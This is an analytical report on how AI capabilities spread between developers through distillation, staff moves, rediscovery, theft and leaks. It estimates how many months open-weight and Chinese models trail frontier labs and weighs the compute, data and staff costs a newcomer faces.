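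Distillation therefore seems able to close part of a capability lag quickly in areas where the follower already has a good base model. It does not give the follower the teacher's training program or the know-how to build the next model, and a student that only imitates its teacher will tend to stay behind it. Nobody appears to have measured how many months of the lag distillation closes. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, still describes its effectiveness and cost as unresolved.

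Developers can make distillation harder by showing less of a model's output. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, partly for competitive reasons, and showed users a summary instead. But customers need to see the final answers and working code, and a rival can train on those.

### Theft and leaks

In 2022 an interviewer asked Nova DasSarma, a security specialist at Anthropic, whether anyone had ever stolen a machine-learning model. She could not think of a case, but added that a victim would have kept quiet. Several cases of stolen information are now public, but none is known to involve the theft of a frontier model's weights.

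In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology for the benefit of China. According to the Justice Department, the pages described Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. This information would help someone build a large training cluster, but it would not give them a model or much information about how to train one.

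The Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on 13 October 2026 and charged him with installing a hidden recording device in an executive conference room. According to The Indian Express, a court filing also says that he looked up internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and that a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. No court has ruled on these accusations. They concern conversations and travel plans, and the newspaper's report mentions no stolen code or weights.

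Reuters has also reported three intrusions from outside:

- **OpenAI, 2023.** A hacker took details about the GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company.
- **OpenAI, July 2026.** Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI got into some internal systems, including the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. They told OpenAI, which thanked them and said it had taken steps against similar attacks.
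- **Anthropic, October 2026.** A start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said that the data included some business contacts and basic account records.

The July case is the most worrying for a company that relies on secret code, because the intruders reached the code. They reported what they found, but if others got in and kept silent, the public record wouldn't show it. In the Anthropic case, the two sides describe the loss differently, and outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth.

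Leaks can also happen without an attacker. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted them publicly within about a week. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, and developers had copied it within hours. This code runs the model as an agent, so it counts as AI code in the sense used here, but the leak included neither the weights nor the training programs.

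Theft is the only route by which a company's entire code or its secret weights can leave at once. It is also the least reliably documented route, because victims have commercial reasons to say nothing and some may never find out.

### If a company stopped publishing

A company can close itself off by no longer publishing papers and code. It can go further and use its models only internally, so that outsiders can't use them.

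| Route | What it mainly carries | Speed in known cases | No more papers or code | Models also kept in-house |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publication | Insights, sometimes code or weights | Months | Ends, except for what others publish | Ends, except for what others publish |
| Staff moves | Insights and tacit know-how | Days, or up to a year with a non-compete | Still works | Still works |
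| Rediscovery | Insights | About two to seven months | Still works, but with fewer clues | Slower, as rivals have no proof that the idea works |
| Distillation | Some of a model's abilities | Probably weeks after a release | Still works | Ends |
| Theft and leaks | Anything in a file, including code and weights | At once | Still works | Still works |

Withholding papers would hurt universities and small companies most, because they rely on papers and can rarely outbid a frontier company for its staff. Large rivals would lose less, because they could still hire the company's staff, train on its models' outputs and see from each release what had become possible.

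The second step prevents distillation and removes much of the evidence that helps others rediscover a method. But it costs the company its revenue from the models it withholds, and a model's existence is hard to hide for long. A journalist seems to have described OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or an early version of it, 11 months before the company announced it. Staff would also keep leaving, unless the company moved its researchers to a place that enforces non-competes or paid them enough to stay.

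If AI systems did most of the research, employees would have less know-how to take to a competitor, and a company could probably keep its methods private for longer. Its weights and code would also become a more valuable target for thieves.

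## How far behind the leaders is everyone else?

Researchers usually measure a leader's advantage as a capability lag, the time between the first model reaching a level of performance and the first follower matching it. Most published figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. For 2026 they range from about two to ten months, and the choice of tests explains much of the spread. Nearly all count from the day a company released its model, so they exclude any earlier private use by the company.

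### Counting the months

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model to score at least as high. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.60. The first closed model to reach that level seems to be Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.45 and came out 153 days earlier, on 18 November 2025, so the lag is about five months.

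The gap in points compares the best models available on the same day. On 20 April, the best closed model in Epoch's table was GPT-5.4 Pro with 157.73 points, 6.1 more than Kimi K2.6. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35. The gap rose by a quarter, while the lag went from 153 days to 156.

Around the end of 2024, open models looked nearly level with closed ones on one measure and far behind on the other. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla put the closed models' lead at 8 percentage points in January 2024, half a point that August and close to zero by February 2025. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) finds the longest lag on record, 9.8 months, at the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. The two used different tests, but the leaders' slow progress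 probably also contributed to the difference. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, note that OpenAI's successors to GPT-4 were mostly cheaper and faster rather than smarter. When the leading models barely improve, a follower can score almost as well as the newest one while only matching a model released many months earlier.

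Epoch calculates the lag for every day of a period and averages the results. The lag grows by a day each day between open releases, so Kimi K2.6 would have been 191 days behind by 28 May if no better open model had appeared. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch re-estimates the index many times from randomly resampled test results and counts an open model as caught up if it is ahead in at least 5% of the runs. Under this lenient rule, the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. It would be six months if the open model had to have the higher score.

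For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months. The gap in points also grew slightly, from about 7 to 8, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 for the newer figure. This is weak evidence of a real change, because old scores change when Epoch updates the index. Kimi K2, from July 2025, had 134.84 points in the first edition and 140.60 in the second. Its distance from GPT-5 shrank from 15 points to 9, although neither model had changed.

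All these figures are what *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, calls "backward-looking". They measure how long ago the leaders reached the level that followers have reached today. How long followers will take to match today's best model can't be known until they do. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Followers improving at OpenAI's pace would need about that long to reach the current frontier, which is twice the headline lag.

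### One model, six answers

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and several groups then measured it. The most pessimistic result came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. CAISI (2026) used nine tests in five fields, including two tests with non-public questions. Britain's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. DeepSeek gave its own estimate in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

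| Source of the estimate | Tests | Comparable closed models | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's published scores, as compared by CAISI | Chosen by DeepSeek | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek's own estimate, reported by CFR | Reasoning and agent tasks | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3–6 months |
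| UK AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated attack on a company network | None; below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine tests, two of them non-public | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and calculates the chance of a right answer as 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). Fitting this formula to all the results puts models on one scale even if they were given different tests. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task were roughly 12 times as high.

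V4 Pro did almost as well as GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests, scoring 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on graduate-level science questions and 97% to its 100% on a mathematics contest. But on a private test of translating programs into other languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Tuning or leaked questions may have raised the public scores. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it didn't pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

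Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that three tests account for most of the difference. On one of them, a hacking test, CAISI ran only some of the questions and estimated the results for the rest. They also think that simple test programs understate what models can do with the coding tools they trained on. This is a fair criticism of the estimated size of the gap, though it applies to closed models too.

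*How far behind are open models* supports the suspicion about public tests. For each score threshold on 17 tests, it measures how long after the first closed model the first open model reached that score. Open models were 4–6 months behind on the nine public tests and 8–10 months behind on the eight private ones. But some of the difference may come from the testing itself. People who run private tests often use other companies' servers to avoid sending their questions to Chinese developers, and those servers sometimes run the models with subtle faults. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in one supposedly private mathematics test, which could have raised its scores.

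### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

Brand and Lambert, as well as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, interpret a chart in CAISI's report as showing that the gap between US and Chinese models was widening. The report's text says only that the US frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months. *How far behind are open models* does find that the lag has grown since January 2025, on both public and private tests.

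Other measurements point the other way. UK AISI found a lag of 6–10 months on hacking tasks through most of 2025, and 4–7 months by July 2026. The newer range comes from Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks and a seven-month-old one on the network attack. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's own index of hacking skills and a newer model, GLM-5.3. Its estimate of 6–7 months is close to the 5.7 months that Lyptus Research found earlier in the year, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The cyber results agree fairly well with each other but show no steady trend.

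Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimated that they lagged closed ones by 4.4 months in September. It used data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla also calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months, but it seems more likely that the rates are imprecise.

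Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest claim, which is that the time open models need to catch up has halved with each period of AI development. They start the clock at the first important closed model of each period and choose tests that people cared about at the time:

- **Early scaling.** Meta's Llama 3.1 405B overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI had offered that model to developers.
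- **Reasoning.** An updated DeepSeek R1 caught up with o1-preview after 8.5 months.
- **Agents.** Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

Three periods is a very small sample, and the result depends on which model starts each one. If the last period starts with GPT-5.2, the time falls by only 30%.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, from 3 December 2026. It puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The lag reported for "open models" is often that of one developer, and the next developer can be almost twice as far behind.

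### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later.

Much of the idea was already public. OpenAI had published a paper in 2023 on rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning, and hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for poker programs that plan ahead. By mid-2024, according to Cloutier and colleagues, every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer. That July, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a reasoning project called Strawberry. DeepSeek also had its own starting point, a reinforcement learning method for mathematics that it had published in February 2024 and later used for R1.

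OpenAI's announcement confirmed that the approach worked and included a few full examples of the model's reasoning, but DeepSeek still had to find a training recipe. Before settling on rewarding correct final answers, it tried rewarding individual steps, as in OpenAI's paper, and searching through possible next steps, much as AlphaGo does. It couldn't make either work well enough. The paper was one of the best public clues, though OpenAI may or may not have used its method for o1.

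DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model only ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, so it had probably begun the work before then. If so, the 130 days overstate how long DeepSeek needed once it knew the approach worked.

Estimates of when DeepSeek caught up vary, even though the case is much studied. *How far behind are open models* puts the lag at 4.3 months, because R1 passed several thresholds that o1-preview had passed first. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 matched the full version of o1, released only 46 days earlier. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, R1 was initially 12.1 points behind and closed the gap only with its May 2025 update. Epoch scores that update at 142.19 and o1 at 142.83, a difference well within the margin of error.

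### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of front-end coding, where models write the visible part of websites. Until then, US officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6–12 months behind.

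The newsletter Interconnects describes K3 as the result of scaling up known ingredients, such as data, algorithms and training environments. Unlike R1, K3 didn't follow a newly announced training method. One of its main design changes grew out of published research. A standard transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Gated DeltaNet, which academic researchers developed and published in late 2024, instead compresses earlier text into a memory of fixed size. Moonshot published a related design in its Kimi Linear paper and then used it in K3, so the idea took about a year and a half to reach a model of this size.

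Moonshot also made the model much sparser, with only 16 of its 896 "experts" active at a time. The company says that with these changes, and better data and training recipes, it got about 2.5 times as much out of its compute as it had with Kimi K2 a year earlier. Part of the architecture came from publications, but Moonshot had to make it work at 2.8 trillion parameters and develop the recipes itself. According to Interconnects, distillation contributed little if anything, though this is a judgement based on the model's quality, since outsiders can't see the training data.

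Interconnects estimated that K3 had reduced the lag from 6–9 months to 3–5. K3 did even better in tests by Cloutier and colleagues, scoring above Claude Fable 5, which was five weeks old, although they still preferred Fable for their own work.

A week after the release, the British and American institutes published hacking results in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a test on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, the strongest US models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best US models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and it was well ahead of GLM-5.2, which reached step 11. The institutes had switched off the US models' safeguards for these tests, so ordinary customers would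 have got less help.

K3 was therefore close to the frontier in some kinds of coding and clearly behind in hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weak hacking results. Moonshot may also have put less effort into those skills. Expressing the gap as a single number of months hides this unevenness, which matters if an intelligence explosion depends on a few research skills rather than average performance.

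### The months before release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before it released the model, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A follower that matched GPT-4 on its release day would have appeared to have no lag at all, but OpenAI would have had the model for seven months. The same correction applies to any pair of models:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's wait − follower's wait

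On the SemiAnalysis tests, the lag between the releases of Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 was 37 days. If Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable. If Moonshot waited 30 days, which is only a guess, the lag between the finished models would then be 37 + 114 − 30 = 121 days, or about four months.

Release dates are the ones that matter to customers, but earlier dates matter more for an intelligence explosion, because a company can use a model for its own research as soon as the model is good enough, possibly before training ends. Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q* in November 2023, and later wrote that Strawberry was a new name for it. If that is right, OpenAI had early results on reasoning about 14 months before R1, though an early result is much less useful than a finished model.

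Cloutier and colleagues point out that long waits before release are nothing new, so they needn't distort the trend in catch-up times. But if leaders wait longer than followers, the measured times are too short. The calculation also leaves out models that developers never release, which Epoch lists among the reasons its own figure may be too small.

### Closed followers and open leaders

Some followers keep their weights private. Meta's Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026 with 155.11 points on Epoch's index, 62 days after Claude Opus 4.6 had passed that level. Alibaba has usually kept its largest models closed. Its Qwen 3.6 Max came out on the same day as Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 and scored slightly lower. When Moonshot's K3 appeared, Interconnects ranked it above the best models from xAI, Meta and Google, which were all closed and came from companies with far more money than Moonshot.

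A leader can also publish a model that is deliberately weaker than its best. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it released GPT-5. Epoch scores gpt-oss-120b at 140.79 and GPT-5 at 150. It also scores the open model below o1, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. This lag reflects OpenAI's decision about which model to give away, since it knew how to build a better one.

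The lag is even longer for people without a data centre. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's set-up for serving the model uses at least 64 AI chips. On the chart in Mozilla's report, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year.

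## What does a newcomer need besides the code?

If Anthropic or OpenAI published its training code with all the settings, a newcomer would still need chips, data, engineers who can keep the chips working together, and enough money to last until customers start paying. It would also need time to train its first model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a follower who understood a rival's methods instantly would need a new training run of perhaps three months, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime.

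### Chips for the final run

The final run is the one that produces the released model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 on 40,000–100,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, for 90–165 days. Renting an H100 cost $1.50–3 an hour. With values near the middle of these ranges, the run cost 60,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours × $2, or about $350 million.

A newcomer can manage with fewer chips. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips in Alibaba's cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. At $2 per chip per hour, those chips would cost about $1 million a day, or around $90 million for a three-month run.

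There are enough chips in the world for many such runs. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest served cloud customers or did other work, such as recommending social media posts. But the leaders are reserving capacity years ahead. Anthropic named compute deals when it filed to sell shares to the public, but the filing leaves the total blank. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* adds up the deals and gets roughly $800 billion. Forlini's (2026) *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* gives a lower figure.

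### Chips for experiments

Before a final run, a company tests ideas at smaller scales, generates data and trains models that it never releases. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 shows how much this costs:

| Use | Spending |
| --- | --- |
| Final runs of released models | About $0.5 billion |
| Experiments, data generation, unreleased models and other research | About $4.5 billion |
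| Running models for users | $1.8 billion |

The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the end of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years and doubled the research figure. Without the doubling, final runs would make up 12% of research and development compute instead of about 10%, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on this assumption.

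Research budgets have grown quickly since then. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected research and development compute at about $9 billion for 2025. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

If most of the spending goes on finding out what works, followers should be able to save most of it by copying. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, tested this with two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before selling shares in Hong Kong. MiniMax spent 22.6% of its research and development compute on final runs and Z.ai spent 12.3%, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%. MiniMax's higher share fits the prediction, but it falls to about 12% if the final runs exclude its video models. Three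 companies are too few to settle the question, but neither follower had learned enough from the leaders to avoid spending most of its budget on experiments.

With published code, a newcomer could skip many of these experiments, but not all of them, because its chips and data would differ from the original developer's.

### The budget of one model

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-4.5 in July 2025. It reports that the model uses 32 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 23 trillion tokens. The main run therefore took about 4.4 × 10^24 operations (6 × 32 billion × 23 trillion) by the rule of thumb used earlier. Denain and Wu assume that chips have a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second and that training reaches 15–35% of it. At 25%, the run needed about 5 million chip-hours, which would cost about $10 million at $2 an hour. Their ranges for speed and price put the cost between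 roughly $5 million and $25 million.

| What the figure covers | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Main run of GLM-4.5 | About $10 million |
| Final runs of all models that Z.ai released over a year | About $27 million |
| Computing services that Z.ai bought for research and development over a year | $216 million |

The last figure is about 22 times the first, and it leaves out salaries and any hardware that Z.ai owns. Some of the $216 million paid for other models. But a company with only $10 million could not have developed GLM-4.5, because it would have had to get every setting right without running any experiments.

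Press figures are usually of the first kind. DeepSeek's $294,000 for R1, which Taboga cites, covers only the reinforcement-learning stage. Training the underlying V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour, and DeepSeek said that this excluded its earlier research. News reports put the cost of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 reasoning model, at $4.6 million. In *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, Lv (2025) reports that the company's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that the number was not official and that the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments were a major part of it.

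If Z.ai had published its code and settings, someone with the same data and chips could have repeated the main run for about $10 million. The difference between that and $216 million is a rough upper limit on how much a copier could have saved on compute by knowing Z.ai's secrets.

### Data and training environments

Much of the text for the first stage of training is public, but the simulated tasks for the later stages are harder to get. A typical task might consist of a software project with a bug and a program that checks whether the model has fixed it. Someone has to build each task and make sure that the model can't pass the check by cheating. Interconnects says that Anthropic's data budgets run to billions of dollars and that China's data industry is far behind.

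Even if the published code included these tasks, they would become less useful over time. A model that always solves a task learns nothing more from it, so each generation of models needs harder ones. Epoch AI argues that distillation can't fully replace these tasks, because models learn to reason across many kinds of problems partly through their own trial and error.

Newcomers can get some of their training data from open-weight models. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early data for the later stages of training its own model, according to Fortune (2026).

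### Staff, money and users

Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, and those at DeepSeek $100,000–200,000. Two hundred people at the higher salary would cost $70 million a year, or 1.4% of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Top researchers earn far more, but the main difficulty in hiring is that few people have run training on tens of thousands of chips. Published code would reduce the need for people who invent methods more than the need for people with this experience.

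A newcomer must also be able to afford a model that loses money. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably didn't earn back its development costs in its four months as OpenAI's main model. The leaders can absorb such losses much more easily than most challengers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it.

Users bring in money and show a company where its model fails. If thousands of programmers reject a coding assistant's changes to a certain kind of program, the company knows which practice tasks to build next. According to Interconnects, Chinese companies first released their weights mainly because they wanted adoption, attention and feedback. The benefit of this feedback is hard to estimate because the companies that have it don't publish comparisons of models trained with and without it.

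Serving users also takes chips. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time after it released K3. At most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, who paid almost seven times what it cost to serve them. A company in that position can fund much of its research from sales.

### Five entrants

| Entrant | Started with | Reached | Main obstacle |
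| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI (2023) | Capital and a very large cluster | Top of some rankings in July 2025, fourth a year later | Efficiency, and probably customers |
| DeepSeek (2023) | A strong team and a hedge fund's chips | A reasoning model close to OpenAI's in January 2025 | Chips |
| Moonshot (2023) | A strong team and large Chinese investors | Close to the frontier in July 2026 | Chips |
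| Thinking Machines (2025) | Senior staff from OpenAI and $2 billion | A good model, clearly below Kimi K3 | Probably compute and departures |
| University of Washington protein group (2020–21) | Experts in the subject and public data | Close to DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months | Compute, for anything much larger |

xAI is the best test of what money can do. In 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis in about four months, and a year later its Grok 4 led several rankings. But Epoch AI considers Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size, and Interconnects ranked Grok 4.5 below Kimi K3 in July 2026. The company now belongs to SpaceX and calls itself SpaceXAI. According to Epoch AI, it was probably fifth in the world in compute in 2025 and has since begun renting some of its capacity to rivals, including Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's contract alone is worth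 up to $120.5 billion. SpaceXAI may simply earn more from rent than it would from its own models, but a shortage of chips can't be what holds it back.

The two Chinese start-ups had the opposite problem. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the American ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been an issue. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek released V4 15 months after R1. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that attempts to train on Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model.

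The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* describes Moonshot's founder, Yang, as a former Tsinghua University professor who had worked at Meta and Google. The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* reports that Moonshot sought $1–2 billion in one round and raised $3.5 billion. Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* that the American rules restricted chips but not capital. Moonshot's researchers were shocked when Interconnects' writer joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100 chips to use.

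Moonshot's chips are also in dispute. Bloomberg's sources said that the 20,000 chips were H200s. Alibaba denied that they were H200s but did not deny the deal. A White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted chips, and Moonshot has not answered. If the accusation is true, K3 is weaker evidence of what a company can do under export controls.

In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably couldn't make up the difference. It expected distillation to narrow the gap several-fold, but thought copying helped rich companies almost as much as poor ones. K3, which appeared three months later, came closer to the frontier than that judgement would suggest, though still well behind in hacking.

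Thinking Machines shows how far experience alone will take a company. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced it in February 2025 with a team that included several of OpenAI's senior researchers, who knew from their own work how a frontier company trains its models. It released its first model, Inkling, 17 months later, and Interconnects called the model strong but not at K3's level. Three of the company's leading researchers had returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Compute was probably a problem too, since the company's $2 billion would have paid for less than five months of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, though it has not published a breakdown of its spending.

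DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in late 2020. The University of Washington group came close to reproducing it from limited public information because a protein model needs a tiny fraction of the compute of a frontier language model. Among general language models, the nearest case is Ai2's Olmo 3, though its largest version has only 32 billion parameters. Epoch AI notes that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens.

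### What limits each kind of actor

A **large firm** with its own chips is limited mainly by its lack of secret code and people who understand it. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, yet in July 2026 Interconnects ranked both below Moonshot. Google has since caught up, which suggests a rich company can do so without anyone else's code. But published code would let a firm like Meta or SpaceXAI catch up sooner, and such a firm could start a comparable training run within weeks.

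A **start-up** with a good team is usually short of compute. Chinese start-ups are held back partly by legal restrictions, while American ones mostly lack the money. A leading lab's code would reduce the number of experiments they need, so it could help them a great deal if they already have enough compute for a final training run.

**States** differ more from each other. A rich state without an AI industry can rent chips but has few people who know how to use them. In September 2023 a government institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which it had trained on up to 4,096 rented chips, and the model led a ranking of open models. The institute did not stay among the leaders, and its releases over the next two years had at most 34 billion parameters. In China, which has many experienced people, chips are the tighter limit.

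Most universities lack the compute to run the code at full scale. Their researchers can understand it and often helped to invent the methods in it, and many leave for companies where they can run it. Published code would still be useful for universities to study.

Compute limits a **small private group** even more. With $100,000, at $2 an hour per chip, it could rent 50,000 chip-hours, a hundredth of what GLM-4.5's main run needed. It would get much more from a released model than from the code used to make it.

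### Secrecy when chips are scarce or plentiful

Secret methods might matter most when chips are plentiful. If every serious developer had as many chips as it could use, the differences between them would come mainly from their methods. Suppose two companies have 200,000 chips each and one finds a way to double its efficiency. It now has the equivalent of twice its rival's compute. A rival with only 20,000 chips, however, would be far behind even if it knew the secret.

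The opposite case starts from the amount of computing needed to rediscover a method. If finding a method takes 600,000 chip-days of experiments, a rival with 100,000 spare chips could do the work in six days. One with 10,000 would need two months, and one with 1,000 would need 20 months, by which time the method might be out of date. A developer that lacks a method can also compensate by using more chips, but only if someone will sell them.

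The second argument seems stronger for companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot, which can afford a final run but not many failures. Secrecy hurts them most because they have to use scarce chips to repeat experiments that someone else has already done. But DeepSeek still built a reasoning model within months of o1, so a shortage of chips probably protects a single big idea less well than hundreds of small settings that each need their own tests. Export controls on chips may therefore also help American companies keep their methods secret, by making each test more expensive for Chinese rivals.

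## Does secrecy speed up or slow down an intelligence explosion?

If five companies each keep their training methods secret, they may each have to make the same discovery separately. This duplication slows overall progress, especially when chips are scarce. But companies fund research partly because they expect to profit from methods their rivals lack, so a field without secrets might do less research. Duplication probably has the larger effect once AI systems do most of the research on a fixed stock of chips, though nobody has measured either effect.

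### Profit and duplicated work

Bostrom examined this trade-off in 2017. He treated a rule for all developers separately from one developer's decision to share.

A law or a strong professional norm might push every developer to publish its methods. According to an argument that goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, everyone could then use existing methods for free right away, but some companies would later spend less on research. They would earn less from a new method if competitors could copy it immediately.

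Bostrom thought that other reasons to do research would survive:

- A company that does original research builds the skill to keep up with everyone else's.
- Whoever learns first that a new technology works can profit from knowing early.
- A software company can give its programs away and sell advice and support.
- Talented researchers prefer employers that let them publish, because publishing builds their reputation.

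Openness would also let researchers at different companies talk freely and avoid repeating each other's experiments. Bostrom concluded that there may be no general answer to whether a rule requiring openness would speed up technical progress, because the effect would depend on the circumstances and the kind of openness.

The case for openness is stronger when a single developer shares more than is good for its business. Its rivals can still profit from their own secrets, so the field gains free methods and loses little of the incentive to invent. Bostrom thought a charitable funder would plausibly speed up progress more by sharing its results, at least in theoretical work and methods of production. He noted a possible exception in Saint-Paul's 2003 economic model, where free inventions can drive out so much commercial research that growth falls. Bostrom expected small increases in openness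 to have at most a modest effect on the speed of AI development.

Events since then give some reason to doubt that AI research needs secrecy to attract money. Moonshot has published weights and detailed papers, and investors still gave it more money than it asked for. But openness brings attention and customers to a company that is behind, and a leader already has those. OpenAI or Anthropic might find it much harder to raise money if they published their code.

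Profit could also contribute directly to an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data that lead to better models. Secrecy strengthens this loop if it lets a company charge more. They expect the loop to be slower than the one in which AI systems improve software. The stock of chips is also fixed during a software intelligence explosion, so a profitable company can outbid its rivals for chips but can't add to the total. Profit would therefore matter mostly before such an explosion, while duplicated work would still waste chips during it.

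### The software feedback loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out a simple model of what might happen once AI systems can do all of AI research and the stock of chips stops growing. The model has three parts:

- **Research input** is all the work that people or AI systems have done on AI software so far.
- **The software level** is the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.
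- **The returns parameter, *r*,** is the number of times the software level doubles when research input doubles.

Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of the software level takes more work than the last. But each doubling also gives the project twice as many AI researchers. The value of *r* determines which effect is stronger.

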